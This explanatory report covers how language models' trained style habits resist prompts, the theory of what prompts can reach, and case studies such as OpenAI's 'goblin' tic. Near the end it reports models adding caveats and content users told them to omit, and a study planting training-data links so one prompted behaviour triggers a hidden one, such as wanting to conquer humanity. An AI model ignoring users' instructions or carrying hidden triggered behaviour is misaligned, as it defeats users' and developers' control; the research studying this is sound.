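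In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can continue a text in its own style. They gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They compared the results with the human author's next 500 words, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. The table shows how often GPT-4o used some of these features relative to the human authors.

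| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "…, ensuring it reaches you by Friday" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That it arrived cracked is regrettable" | 2.6 |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "replacement", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "prompt and courteous" | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | "Your refund was issued" | about 0.5 |

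The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of GPT-4o's texts, at 155 times the human rate. Such words are normal in fiction, but GPT-4o used them across genres.

Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. Llama 3 models with only their initial training used most style features at close to human rates, but their post-trained versions did not. Post-training therefore seems to cause much of the difference from human style. This doesn't make the models without post-training better writers, since one repeated the name Deborah 308 times in a single text.

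*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) also found that newer post-trained models use a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older untuned models and human journalists. The newer and older models differ in both age and post-training, so the Llama comparison is better evidence about the cause.

Some models do much better than GPT-4o. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models with British texts. They combined features that tend to occur together into six scales, such as narrative versus non-narrative. Most models drifted from a conversational style towards dense, informational prose, but they fairly easily matched how narrative a text was. Some models came very close to the original style.

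The wording of the prompt also affects style. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, had GPT-3.5 write student essays and Wikipedia entries. The essays and entries used common grammatical words in almost the same way with one prompt but differed clearly with another, though still less than human-written ones do.

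A model's style can affect even a text it is only supposed to correct. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked for minimal edits to essays increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent and cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. When people revised essays, they typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 percent. First-person pronouns are typical of a personal voice. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), first-person pronouns, contractions, and words such as "well" and "anyway" helped distinguish student reports written before language models became widespread from later ones.

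### Imitating one person

Matching a person is harder than matching a genre, because the differences between two people's emails are often small. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 ordinary authors. The models received a summary of a text the author had written, plus five other texts by that author, and had to recreate the full text from the summary in the author's style. For comparison, four of the models also worked from the summary alone.

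The researchers trained classifiers on the authors' real writing and counted an imitation as a success if the imitated author was among a classifier's top five predictions. The table shows the success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash and for the authors' own texts.

| Genre | Summary only | With five samples | Author's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
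| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |

The high score for news is weak evidence that the model imitated style, because it did almost as well without seeing any samples. Journalists cover different subjects, so the classifier could often recognise the author from the topic. In the other genres, the samples roughly doubled the success rate, but the model's blogs and forum posts still scored far below the authors' own texts.

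Wang and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with informal writing, but this depends on the measure. They also built a profile of each author from features such as word categories and sentence patterns, then matched each text to the closest profile. In a smaller test with three models, imitation blog posts matched the right author 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for real posts in the full test.

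However, the imitations were further from the authors' profiles than real texts were. An imitation can be closer to its target than to any other author without being very close to it. The samples apparently moved the output towards the author's style without removing the model's own.

Giving the models up to ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text worsened the results, lowering the success rate for emails from 69.3 to 36.0 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that such samples show too little of an author's range.

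When the prompt also included up to 50 words from the opening of the real text, GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, classified 21.7 percent of the blog continuations as human, up from 9.0 percent, but the classifiers recognised the author less often. GPTZero may detect some companies' models better than others, and no human readers judged the texts. The models tested are also old now.

### What replaced prefilling?

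Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to skip introductions, enforce formats such as JSON, and keep a character's voice in role-play. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not accept prefilling.

Anthropic explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Reasoning may be another factor, since prefilling never worked with Claude's extended thinking mode, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows what Anthropic recommends instead.

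| Old use of prefilling | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format | Structured outputs, which restrict the reply to a schema |
| Skipping phrases such as "Here is the summary" | An instruction to answer directly, and a program that removes any introduction that slips through |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to continue |
| Inserting reminders in a long conversation | The same reminders in the user's message |

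Developers have to rely on a description, a role or a sample to set the voice. They can also tell the model which words to begin with, but this only makes that opening more likely. If the instruction raised the share of casual openings in the earlier example from 5 to 80 percent, the chance of a casual reply would be 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.724, compared with 0.90 for a prefill.

According to the *Assistant Prefill & Stop Sequences Guide* for the software framework MemberJunction, OpenAI's and Google's services don't support prefilling, but it still works with models that people run on their own computers through the program Ollama.

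### The em dash

*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) calls the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, an "informal hallmark" of AI writing. Many ChatGPT users told the model to stop using it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT would use it anyway.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "small but happy win". Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) quotes him as saying that if users banned em dashes in their custom instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every conversation, it "finally does what it's supposed to do". OpenAI's statement, quoted in Heise's *Sam Altman*, was more cautious, describing ChatGPT as "better" at avoiding em dashes when told to. Users who gave no such instruction would still see them.

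A few months later, *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured how well such bans work. Models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics with no style instruction, a ban on markdown, or a ban on both markdown and em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
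| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes banned too | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ban clearly affected GPT-4.1, but not enough to satisfy a user. At 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words, a 200-word email would contain 0.77 on average. If em dashes occurred independently, about 54 percent of such emails would contain at least one (1 − exp(−0.77)).

All four models received the same instruction, so its wording can't explain why it failed in GPT-4.1 and worked in GPT-5.4. Freeburg used no system prompt, so a hidden instruction from the developer is also an unlikely explanation. The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI changed the model's training. GPT-5.4 also used few em dashes when it wasn't told to avoid them, so its tendency to use them had weakened. Altman's announcement described an earlier stage, when users still had to include the instruction but the model had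 become able to follow it.

Freeburg theorizes that models use em dashes in prose because they learn from large amounts of markdown, in which dashes often mark boundaries. In this theory, a ban on markdown doesn't stop em dashes because they are also ordinary punctuation, and post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

The evidence that post-training affects em dash use is much better than the evidence that markdown does. Banning markdown, without mentioning em dashes, removed 98 percent of them from Claude Opus 4.6's output. A Llama model with only its initial training produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, while eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 per 1,000. This model therefore showed no excess of em dashes for post-training to increase.

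The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so em dashes are poor evidence that a model wrote a text. The range also shows why banning a feature differs from imitating a person. The ban lowered Claude's rate from well above the human average to zero, which would be just as wrong for a writer who likes em dashes.

Features that a user can name are the easiest to change. In a test of 12 models, Freeburg found that one instruction removed all headings, lists and bold text in 11 of them. Tone is also easy to change by describing it or giving the model a role. Sentence structure is harder, because matching a person means using each construction at about the right rate. GPT-4o uses participial clauses at about 5.3 times the human rate, so a prompt would have to lower their scores by roughly ln 5.3 ≈ 1.7 wherever one might begin. That is a modest change, but "write in the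 same style" doesn't specify it, and "never use participial clauses" would push the rate below the human one.

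## Can a prompt make a model do anything, or only what training prepared it for?

A behaviour is reachable if some prompt would produce it without any change to the model's weights. When a model fails to match a particular person's sentence structure, the right prompt may be hard to find or may not exist. Theory gives two answers that seem to conflict. One is that a prompt only selects among tasks the model has learned, so anything else requires further training. The other treats a prompt like a computer program, in which case a single model could do anything a computer can.

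### The prompt as evidence

A model that learns from letters, recipes and jokes predicts the next word better if it can tell which of these it is reading. "Dear Sir or Madam" is evidence for a formal letter, and formal words become more likely after it. The Bayesian account explains in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to a task from the prompt alone, in these terms. Training gives the model a prior, which is a probability for each task before it reads anything. The prompt updates those probabilities, and the prediction is an average over tasks:

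p(next | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) × p(next | prompt, task)

where p(task | prompt) is proportional to p(task) × p(prompt | task).

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why training should lead to this formula. No predictor that has to infer the task from the text can do better on average than the formula, so a network that minimises its prediction errors over many tasks should approach it, given enough capacity and training. The network doesn't carry out the calculation explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the process "amortized" inference, because the network learns the computationally demanding rule once, during training, and reuses it for every prompt.

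Suppose a model was trained only on coin flips, half from a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time and half from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. The prompt is three heads, HHH. The 80 percent coin produces this with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and the 20 percent coin with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The probability that the prompt came from the 80 percent coin is therefore 0.512 / 0.520, or 98.5 percent, and the probability of another head is 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2 ≈ 0.79.

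| Prompt | Weight on the 80 percent coin | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| H | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| HHH | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| HHHHHH | 0.9998 | 0.7999 |

More heads bring the prediction closer to 0.8 but never above it, because an average can't exceed its largest term. No prompt can make this model imitate a coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time; that would require changing the weights.

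The limit comes from the training data. If the model had trained on coins of every bias, all equally common, its best prediction after h heads in n flips would be (h + 1) / (n + 2), known as Laplace's rule. A prompt of 18 heads would give 19 / 20 = 0.95. A single tail would lower this to about 0.90, but after a prompt of 1,000 flips with 950 heads, one more tail would hardly change the prediction.

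### Prompting compared with changing the weights

Genewein and colleagues show that a long enough prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor's predictions nearly optimal for any single task that its prior includes, by moving almost all the weight to that task. Prompting may fail if the target requires behaviour unlike that of any task in training. A coin that lands heads 37 percent of the time is not such a target for a model trained on coins across the full range of biases, even if that exact bias never came up.

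Prompting can also fail when the target is a mixture of familiar tasks. Suppose a model has been trained on coins of every bias, and a developer wants it to expect a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, with equal probability. Its predicted probability of heads should start at 0.5 and rise to 0.79 after three heads. A prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails gives the right starting point, but it leads the model to put nearly all the weight on coins that are close to fair. After three more heads, the prediction is only 54 / 105 = 0.51.

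This failure depends on the shape of the prior. A prior that gives every bias equal weight is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The probability of any series of flips, as a function of the coin's bias, is also log-concave, so the product of the two can have only one peak, while the target needs two. If training had instead included only the 20 and 80 percent coins, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave the desired mixture in place.

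Genewein and colleagues tested this on two small networks, a transformer, the type behind current language models, and an LSTM, an older type that stores what it reads in a fixed-size memory. They trained both on flips of coins with every possible bias. They then adapted the networks to a target by searching all 64 prompts of six flips, changing the weights, or tuning a soft prompt, which is a series of learned vectors that replaces ordinary token vectors.

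| Target | Best six-flip prompt | Six-vector soft prompt | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20 percent coin | Not optimal | Optimal | Optimal with several methods |
| Mixture of 20 and 80 percent coins | Not optimal | Improved, not optimal | Optimal with some methods |

The six-flip prompts failed on the single coin because they were too short. By Laplace's rule, six flips give a prediction of 0.125 with no heads and 0.25 with one, so no six-flip prompt gives 0.2. Length doesn't explain the failure on the mixture, at least for soft prompts, since 25 vectors also failed to solve it.

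Soft prompts are more powerful than text because their vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary, so they can put a network into states that no text produces. They even brought a transformer with random weights close to optimal predictions on both the two-coin mixture and coins of every bias. Its performance fell quickly after 50 flips, the length used for tuning, and the method had little effect on an untrained LSTM. The Bayesian account can't explain the transformer's success, because an untrained network has no learned tasks to choose from.

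Users can't type a soft prompt into a chat window, and a developer normally needs access to the model's internals to tune one. Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to beat text in large models too, given enough tuning data, but they did not test this. They also cite work showing that soft prompts are hard to interpret.

### Why the best prompt can look wrong

The most effective prompt isn't always a typical example of the task. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) trained models on flips of two coins, one that lands heads 20 percent of the time and one that lands heads 70 percent of the time. They then searched for the prompt that best made the models imitate the 70 percent coin. In theory, the best prompt is all heads.

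Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 percent coin by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. A typical ten-flip sample, with seven heads, gives odds of

3.5⁷ × 0.375³ ≈ 339 to 1

while ten heads give 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000 to 1. A 70 percent coin lands heads ten times in a row less than 3 percent of the time, but such a run is the strongest available evidence against the 20 percent coin.

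The same prompt would be a mistake for a model trained on coins of every bias. After ten heads, that model predicts another head with probability 11 / 12 = 0.92. After seven heads and three tails, the probability is 0.67, which is much closer to the target. Nobody can tell which prompt is better without knowing what the model was trained on.

Wenliang and colleagues found something similar in a game with two slot machines of unknown payout rates. They trained models on the moves of players ranging from random to expert. Each prompt showed eight moves and their results, and the model then made 300 moves on new machines. The best prompts mostly showed repeated choices of the machine that was paying out, and the model earned more after these than after demonstrations by the expert. An expert tries both machines early on, as a random player does, so eight expert moves are probably weak evidence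 of skill.

They also tested language models on film reviews, using a large set of prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. The prompt that best predicted positive reviews was not always positive itself. With 250 reviews, the search rarely identified the best prompt in the set, and it needed about 1,700 to find it half the time. Searches for better prompts often use only about 200 examples, so chance may strongly affect which prompt they select. Selecting a slightly worse prompt may matter little, though, because in several of the coin experiments many prompts performed almost equally well.

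### Prompts as programs

The argument that a prompt can make a model do anything comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. For every calculation an ordinary computer can do, there is a Turing machine that can do it, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. A system with this ability is called Turing-complete.

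Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompting can be Turing-complete. They design one transformer, with fixed weights and a vocabulary of 23 tokens, that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes. Its instructions move along a tape, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. This program, for example, reverses the value of one cell:

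| Number | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell holds 1, go to 3 |
| 1 | Write 1 |
| 2 | If the cell holds 1, go to 4 |
| 3 | Write 0 |
| 4 | Halt |

If the cell holds 1, the machine jumps to instruction 3, writes 0 and halts. If it holds 0, the machine writes 1, and instruction 2 then skips the line that would change it back to 0.

The transformer writes down each step as it carries it out. These tokens serve as its memory, because the recorded moves and writes are enough to work out what each tape contains and where the machine is on it. The method depends on written steps, much like chain-of-thought prompting. A transformer that has to answer at once can't even tell whether a string of arbitrary length contains an odd number of ones. The method is also reasonably efficient, since simulating t steps of a two-tape Turing machine takes a number of tokens roughly proportional to t.

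Qiu and colleagues chose the network's weights so that it would run programs, and they assumed exact arithmetic and unlimited text. Their result shows what a transformer could do, but it doesn't show what training on ordinary text produces.

Two other studies tested models that companies had already trained. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) used a version of Llama 4. In the Llama experiment, a program shows the model a system prompt and the first two symbols of a long string. The model replies with one or two symbols. The program adds them to the end of the string, moves one symbol along and repeats. With 1,857 rules for which symbols to add, this procedure can imitate a universal Turing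 machine. An automated search found a system prompt that made Llama 4 apply every rule correctly at temperature zero. Gemini did the same with a set of 2,027 rules.

At each step, the model only has to reproduce an entry in a finite table. The system can perform any computation because it repeats this lookup on a string of unlimited length. Every step has to be right, and small error rates compound, as they do with long lists of instructions. At 99.99 percent accuracy per step, only about 37 percent of runs would complete 10,000 steps without an error.

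Lewandowski and colleagues obtained the same result from networks with random weights. They left the network untrained and trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols into inputs that produced the right outputs. They conclude that a model has its computational power before training, and that training makes it easier to program because people can use ordinary language instead of a special code.

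This distinction is useful, but it also shows that we can infer little about practical prompting from universality. The random network is universal but can't summarise a complaint. Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that failures on reasoning tests can't reflect inherent computational limits. That holds for a model in a loop with unlimited memory, but not necessarily for a single answer of limited length.

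### A limit on text prompts

By contrast, Yu, Liu and colleagues proved a limit on hard prompts (ordinary text prompts, as opposed to soft ones) in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (September 2026). For some sets of questions, no transformer of the standard type they define can give every possible set of answers with high probability, even if the user chooses a new prompt for each set of answers. The proof needs only two questions.

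1. Take two different questions of equal length.
2. Require two answers that share a long opening and differ only in their last token, which must be A for one question and B for the other.
3. Each prompt can make only a limited number of answer pairs likely, and there are only so many prompts of up to N tokens. Some shared opening therefore defeats all of them, and the prompt must be longer than N.
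4. By the time the model reaches the last token, the question sits between a very long prompt and a very long shared opening. Attention scores in a given transformer have a maximum, so the question's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as N grows. The model's probabilities for the last token become almost the same for both questions.
5. The model now needs a high probability for A after one question and for B after the other. If the two sets of probabilities are almost identical, A and B have to share a total of about 1, so they can't both be close to 1.

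In the proof, the two probabilities add up to at most 1.1, so their geometric mean is at most 0.55, only slightly above the 0.5 from choosing the last token by coin toss.

The theorem requires answers of unlimited length. Yu and colleagues prove that if answers have a maximum length, then for any set of questions in which none is the beginning of another, there exists a transformer that gives any chosen answers when given the right prompt. That transformer stores every possible set of answers, and the prompt identifies one of them.

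The question's share of attention also shrinks slowly as the surrounding text grows, as a system prompt's does in a long conversation. A 20-token question with attention scores 10 points higher than all other text would still receive 31 percent of the attention among a million other tokens, but only 0.4 percent among 100 million. The theorem doesn't establish whether the effect matters at the lengths people use.

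There are too few short prompts to make every longer answer likely. After a given prompt and question, at most one answer can have a probability above one half. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵ five-token prompts but 50,000¹⁰ ten-token answers, so for any given question, almost none of those answers has a five-token prompt that raises its probability above one half. Most of them are gibberish that nobody would request, so the limit is less severe in practice.

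Even if a suitable prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and many useful prompts are easy to write.

They also ran a small experiment with 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The table shows how many each model solved on the first attempt.

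| Prompt | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Request for a step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hints for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

Yu and colleagues take this as support for making a prompt's length proportional to the answer's. But the prompts contain hints from worked solutions, so they differ in content as well as length. The longest prompt also did much better than none. In their theory, an extremely long prompt makes a model give the same answer to different questions, and these models were far from that point. The irrelevant hints interfered, as unsuitable examples can, but the models still used the relevant ones.

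### Why the results don't contradict each other

Yu and colleagues write that their theorem is compatible with Turing-complete prompting because Qiu and colleagues used a specially constructed transformer. But the theorem covers every transformer of the type it defines, including constructed ones, so this can't be the full explanation. The two proofs make different assumptions about how the transformer works and what it has to do.

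| | Turing-complete prompting | Limit on text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | All weight on the top-scoring positions | Some weight on every position, with limited scores |
| Text before the answer | As many written steps as needed | None |
| Measure of success | Most probable token is right at every step | Right answer has a high probability |

The difference in attention matters most. If a transformer can give all its attention to one position, a question's influence doesn't shrink as more text surrounds it. Written steps also help because they can differ between the two questions long before the last token, and the proof of the limit holds only if everything after the question is identical. With greedy decoding, a probability of 0.51 for A after one question and 0.49 after the other would be enough to produce different answers.

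In the coin example, the limit instead comes from the prior, which contains only two tasks. Genewein and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a theoretical predictor called the Solomonoff mixture, whose prior includes every source of data that a computer could simulate. A prompt can make this predictor closely imitate any of these sources, including a mixture of two coins, but the prompt may have to be extremely long. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

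Language models fall somewhere between these extremes. Their training text contains descriptions of procedures as well as examples, so unlike the coin model, they can take a written request for 95 percent heads. A model that has learned to follow such descriptions can produce combinations that never appeared in training. It still has to turn the description into the right probabilities, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

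### Applying the theory to deployed models

One way to test whether a language model behaves like a Bayesian predictor is to compare its current prediction with its predictions one step later. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor can't expect its own prediction to rise or fall. In the example with the 20 and 80 percent coins, the probability of heads after HHH is 0.791. Another head would raise it to 0.798 and a tail would lower it to 0.765. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is

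0.791 × 0.798 + 0.209 × 0.765 ≈ 0.791

which equals the current prediction. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a 2024 study tested this requirement, called the martingale condition, and found that language models violate it. The Bayesian account is therefore at best an approximation for these models, and a limit that holds exactly for an ideal predictor may not hold exactly for them.

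Post-training weakens the connection further. The argument for the Bayesian formula assumes that training minimises prediction errors, but reinforcement learning rewards whole answers. It can make one kind of answer dominant even if it was rare in the original text, which may partly explain why some habits persist despite instructions against them.

A language model's prior is also unknown. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the model's tasks are implicit in its training, so nobody can list them or set their probabilities directly. It proposes training a model to infer the prior from several related datasets in its input, which would let users change the prior through the prompt. For existing models, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as a substantially new task.

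A developer whose prompts keep failing can't tell from theory whether no prompt can produce the behaviour or they haven't found the right one. Fine-tuning may produce the behaviour, but that wouldn't settle the question either, because an untried prompt might have worked too.

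## Why do trained habits survive instructions against them?

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the habit grew over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the training of one optional personality. The case is useful because OpenAI could examine the training data and rewards as well as the output, and outside researchers rarely have that access.

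### How the goblins spread

After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. When the numbers climbed again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that many of the mentions came from users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions. Per response, the word was therefore

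(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common with Nerdy as without it.

The system prompt explains only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded answers that suited the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of these words rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt.

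The softmax function may explain why the proportions match. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor under any prompt. If training adds 1.1 to the score of "goblin" everywhere, the word becomes about three times as common. Mentions might rise from 2 to 6 per 100 responses with the Nerdy prompt, and from 2 to 6 per 10,000 without it. The equal proportional growth that OpenAI saw is consistent with a change in weights that all prompts share.

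Reusing the model's answers as training data can then strengthen the habit. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics.

OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI so added a developer instruction to Codex, its programming agent, to suppress those words. For users who wanted the creatures back, it also published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions before starting Codex.

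### Suppression and removal

Codex's instruction suppressed the habit but didn't remove it, because the weights stayed the same. Suppose training has raised the score of "goblin" by 3 and the instruction lowers it by 4. With the instruction in the prompt, the word is rarer than it would have been without the faulty training. If the instruction is deleted, the word is about 20 times as common as it would have been without that training (exp(3) ≈ 20).

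This case doesn't show how well the instruction worked, because OpenAI doesn't report how often Codex used creature words with and without it. Running the same programming tasks both ways would measure this. The effect is hard to guess from other bans because the same instruction against em dashes eliminated them in GPT-5.4 but left many in GPT-4.1.

### Answers that go on too long

A more common habit is adding things the user didn't ask for. Han (2026) studied this in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* by fine-tuning three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on the same requests but with different answers. The baseline version learned from answers proportionate to the question, the expansive version from answers with added context and help, and the minimal version from answers with only what was necessary. Han then gave each version 50 new requests in Chinese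 with an instruction to keep the answer narrow. The table shows the average answer length in characters.

| Version | "Be informative but don't ramble" | "Stay within the request" | "Don't add unasked help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.4 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| Expansive | 33.8 | 40.4 | 28.6 |
| Minimal | 28.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 |

The column headings paraphrase the instructions. The expansive version wrote more than the baseline under all three instructions, though the difference under the last one could be due to chance. Han concludes that training a model not to say too little makes it harder for users to narrow its answers.

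The gaps alone are weak evidence for this. If one model normally writes 60 characters and another 30, an instruction that halves both still leaves a gap of 15, even though both models responded equally well. Han also acknowledges that the expansive version's training answers were longer, so it may partly have learned to write at length. The minimal version's answers were slightly longer than the baseline's, so the model trained on short answers was not the easiest to keep short.

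In a second, more direct test of the habit, Han supplied an answer that was already sufficient and let the model continue. The expansive version stopped immediately in 48 of 100 cases, compared with 62 for the baseline and 63 for the minimal version. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 3, 49 and 71.

Models can exceed a request by planning too much content or by continuing after a sufficient answer. Of 80 responses, 10 percent planned too much, 24 percent continued too long, and another 10 percent did both. This distinction matters when wording an instruction. Asking the expansive version of another small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, for the same information in fewer words shortened its average answer from 337 to 252 characters, while asking it to cut content shortened the average to 118.

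Han also tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and a Claude model, by telling them not to add caveats, next steps or moral comments. All six sometimes added them anyway, much as models with thinking inertia keep writing out their reasoning. Han gave one point for each partial failure and two for each complete one. For unwanted caveats, GPT-5.1 scored 4 and GPT-5 mini scored 10. These totals can be used to compare the models, but they are not failure rates.

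Further training reversed the habit in the small Qwen model. After Han trained the expansive version to prefer minimal answers, its average lengths under the first two instructions fell to 14.3 and 13.0 characters, although each average comes from only 12 requests.

### Prompts that bring out more than they ask for

The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, and the model's answers also included goblins. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created similar links between behaviours. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated behaviours, mixed them with ordinary web text, and trained a model to predict the combined text. Afterwards the model showed neither behaviour when they asked it ordinary questions. They then gave it system prompts that requested one behaviour without mentioning the other. The table shows how often the other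 behaviour appeared, averaged over three prompts with 100 responses each.

| Character | Behaviour in the prompt | Behaviour not in the prompt | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 45% |

Models that had not trained on the documents showed the second behaviour in 0 percent of responses to the same prompts. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a request for owls would be evidence that the text comes from Acaciawl, who also likes acacias.

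Fine-tuning the model on the first behaviour had a similar effect. The second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses across the three characters and two models. The link was fairly specific. When the model was trained to express interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, it expressed a wish to conquer humanity in only 10 percent of responses.

Links could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added training documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. They then fine-tuned a model solely to explain science like a rubber duck, and it recommended whisky in 64 percent of responses. No document had paired whisky with rubber ducks, so a developer who searched the training data for that pairing would find nothing.

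The rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. The documents presented the two behaviours as signs of the same character, and some stated that those who prefer other animals also prefer other trees. The test questions also invited the second behaviour, for example by asking for the model's favourite tree. It is unclear whether training on ordinary text creates links this strong. But the experiment shows that a developer can't foresee all of a prompt's effects by reading it, since some depend on what the model associates with the request.

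### Do models all give the same answers?

Post-training can also narrow the range of a model's answers, which an instruction to "be original" has to counteract. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1. They represented each answer's meaning as a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

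Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the similarities are high partly because all the answers respond to the same request. Jiang and colleagues had used as their baseline the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

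Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers included a river, compared with 90.2 percent in the original study. These figures show strong concentration, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. There is also no good human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might do so nearly as often.

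### Why would training favour the typical answer?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame part of the loss of variety on the people who rate answers for post-training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters give higher marks to typical answers, training will favour those answers even when others are just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward for an answer y as

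r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y)

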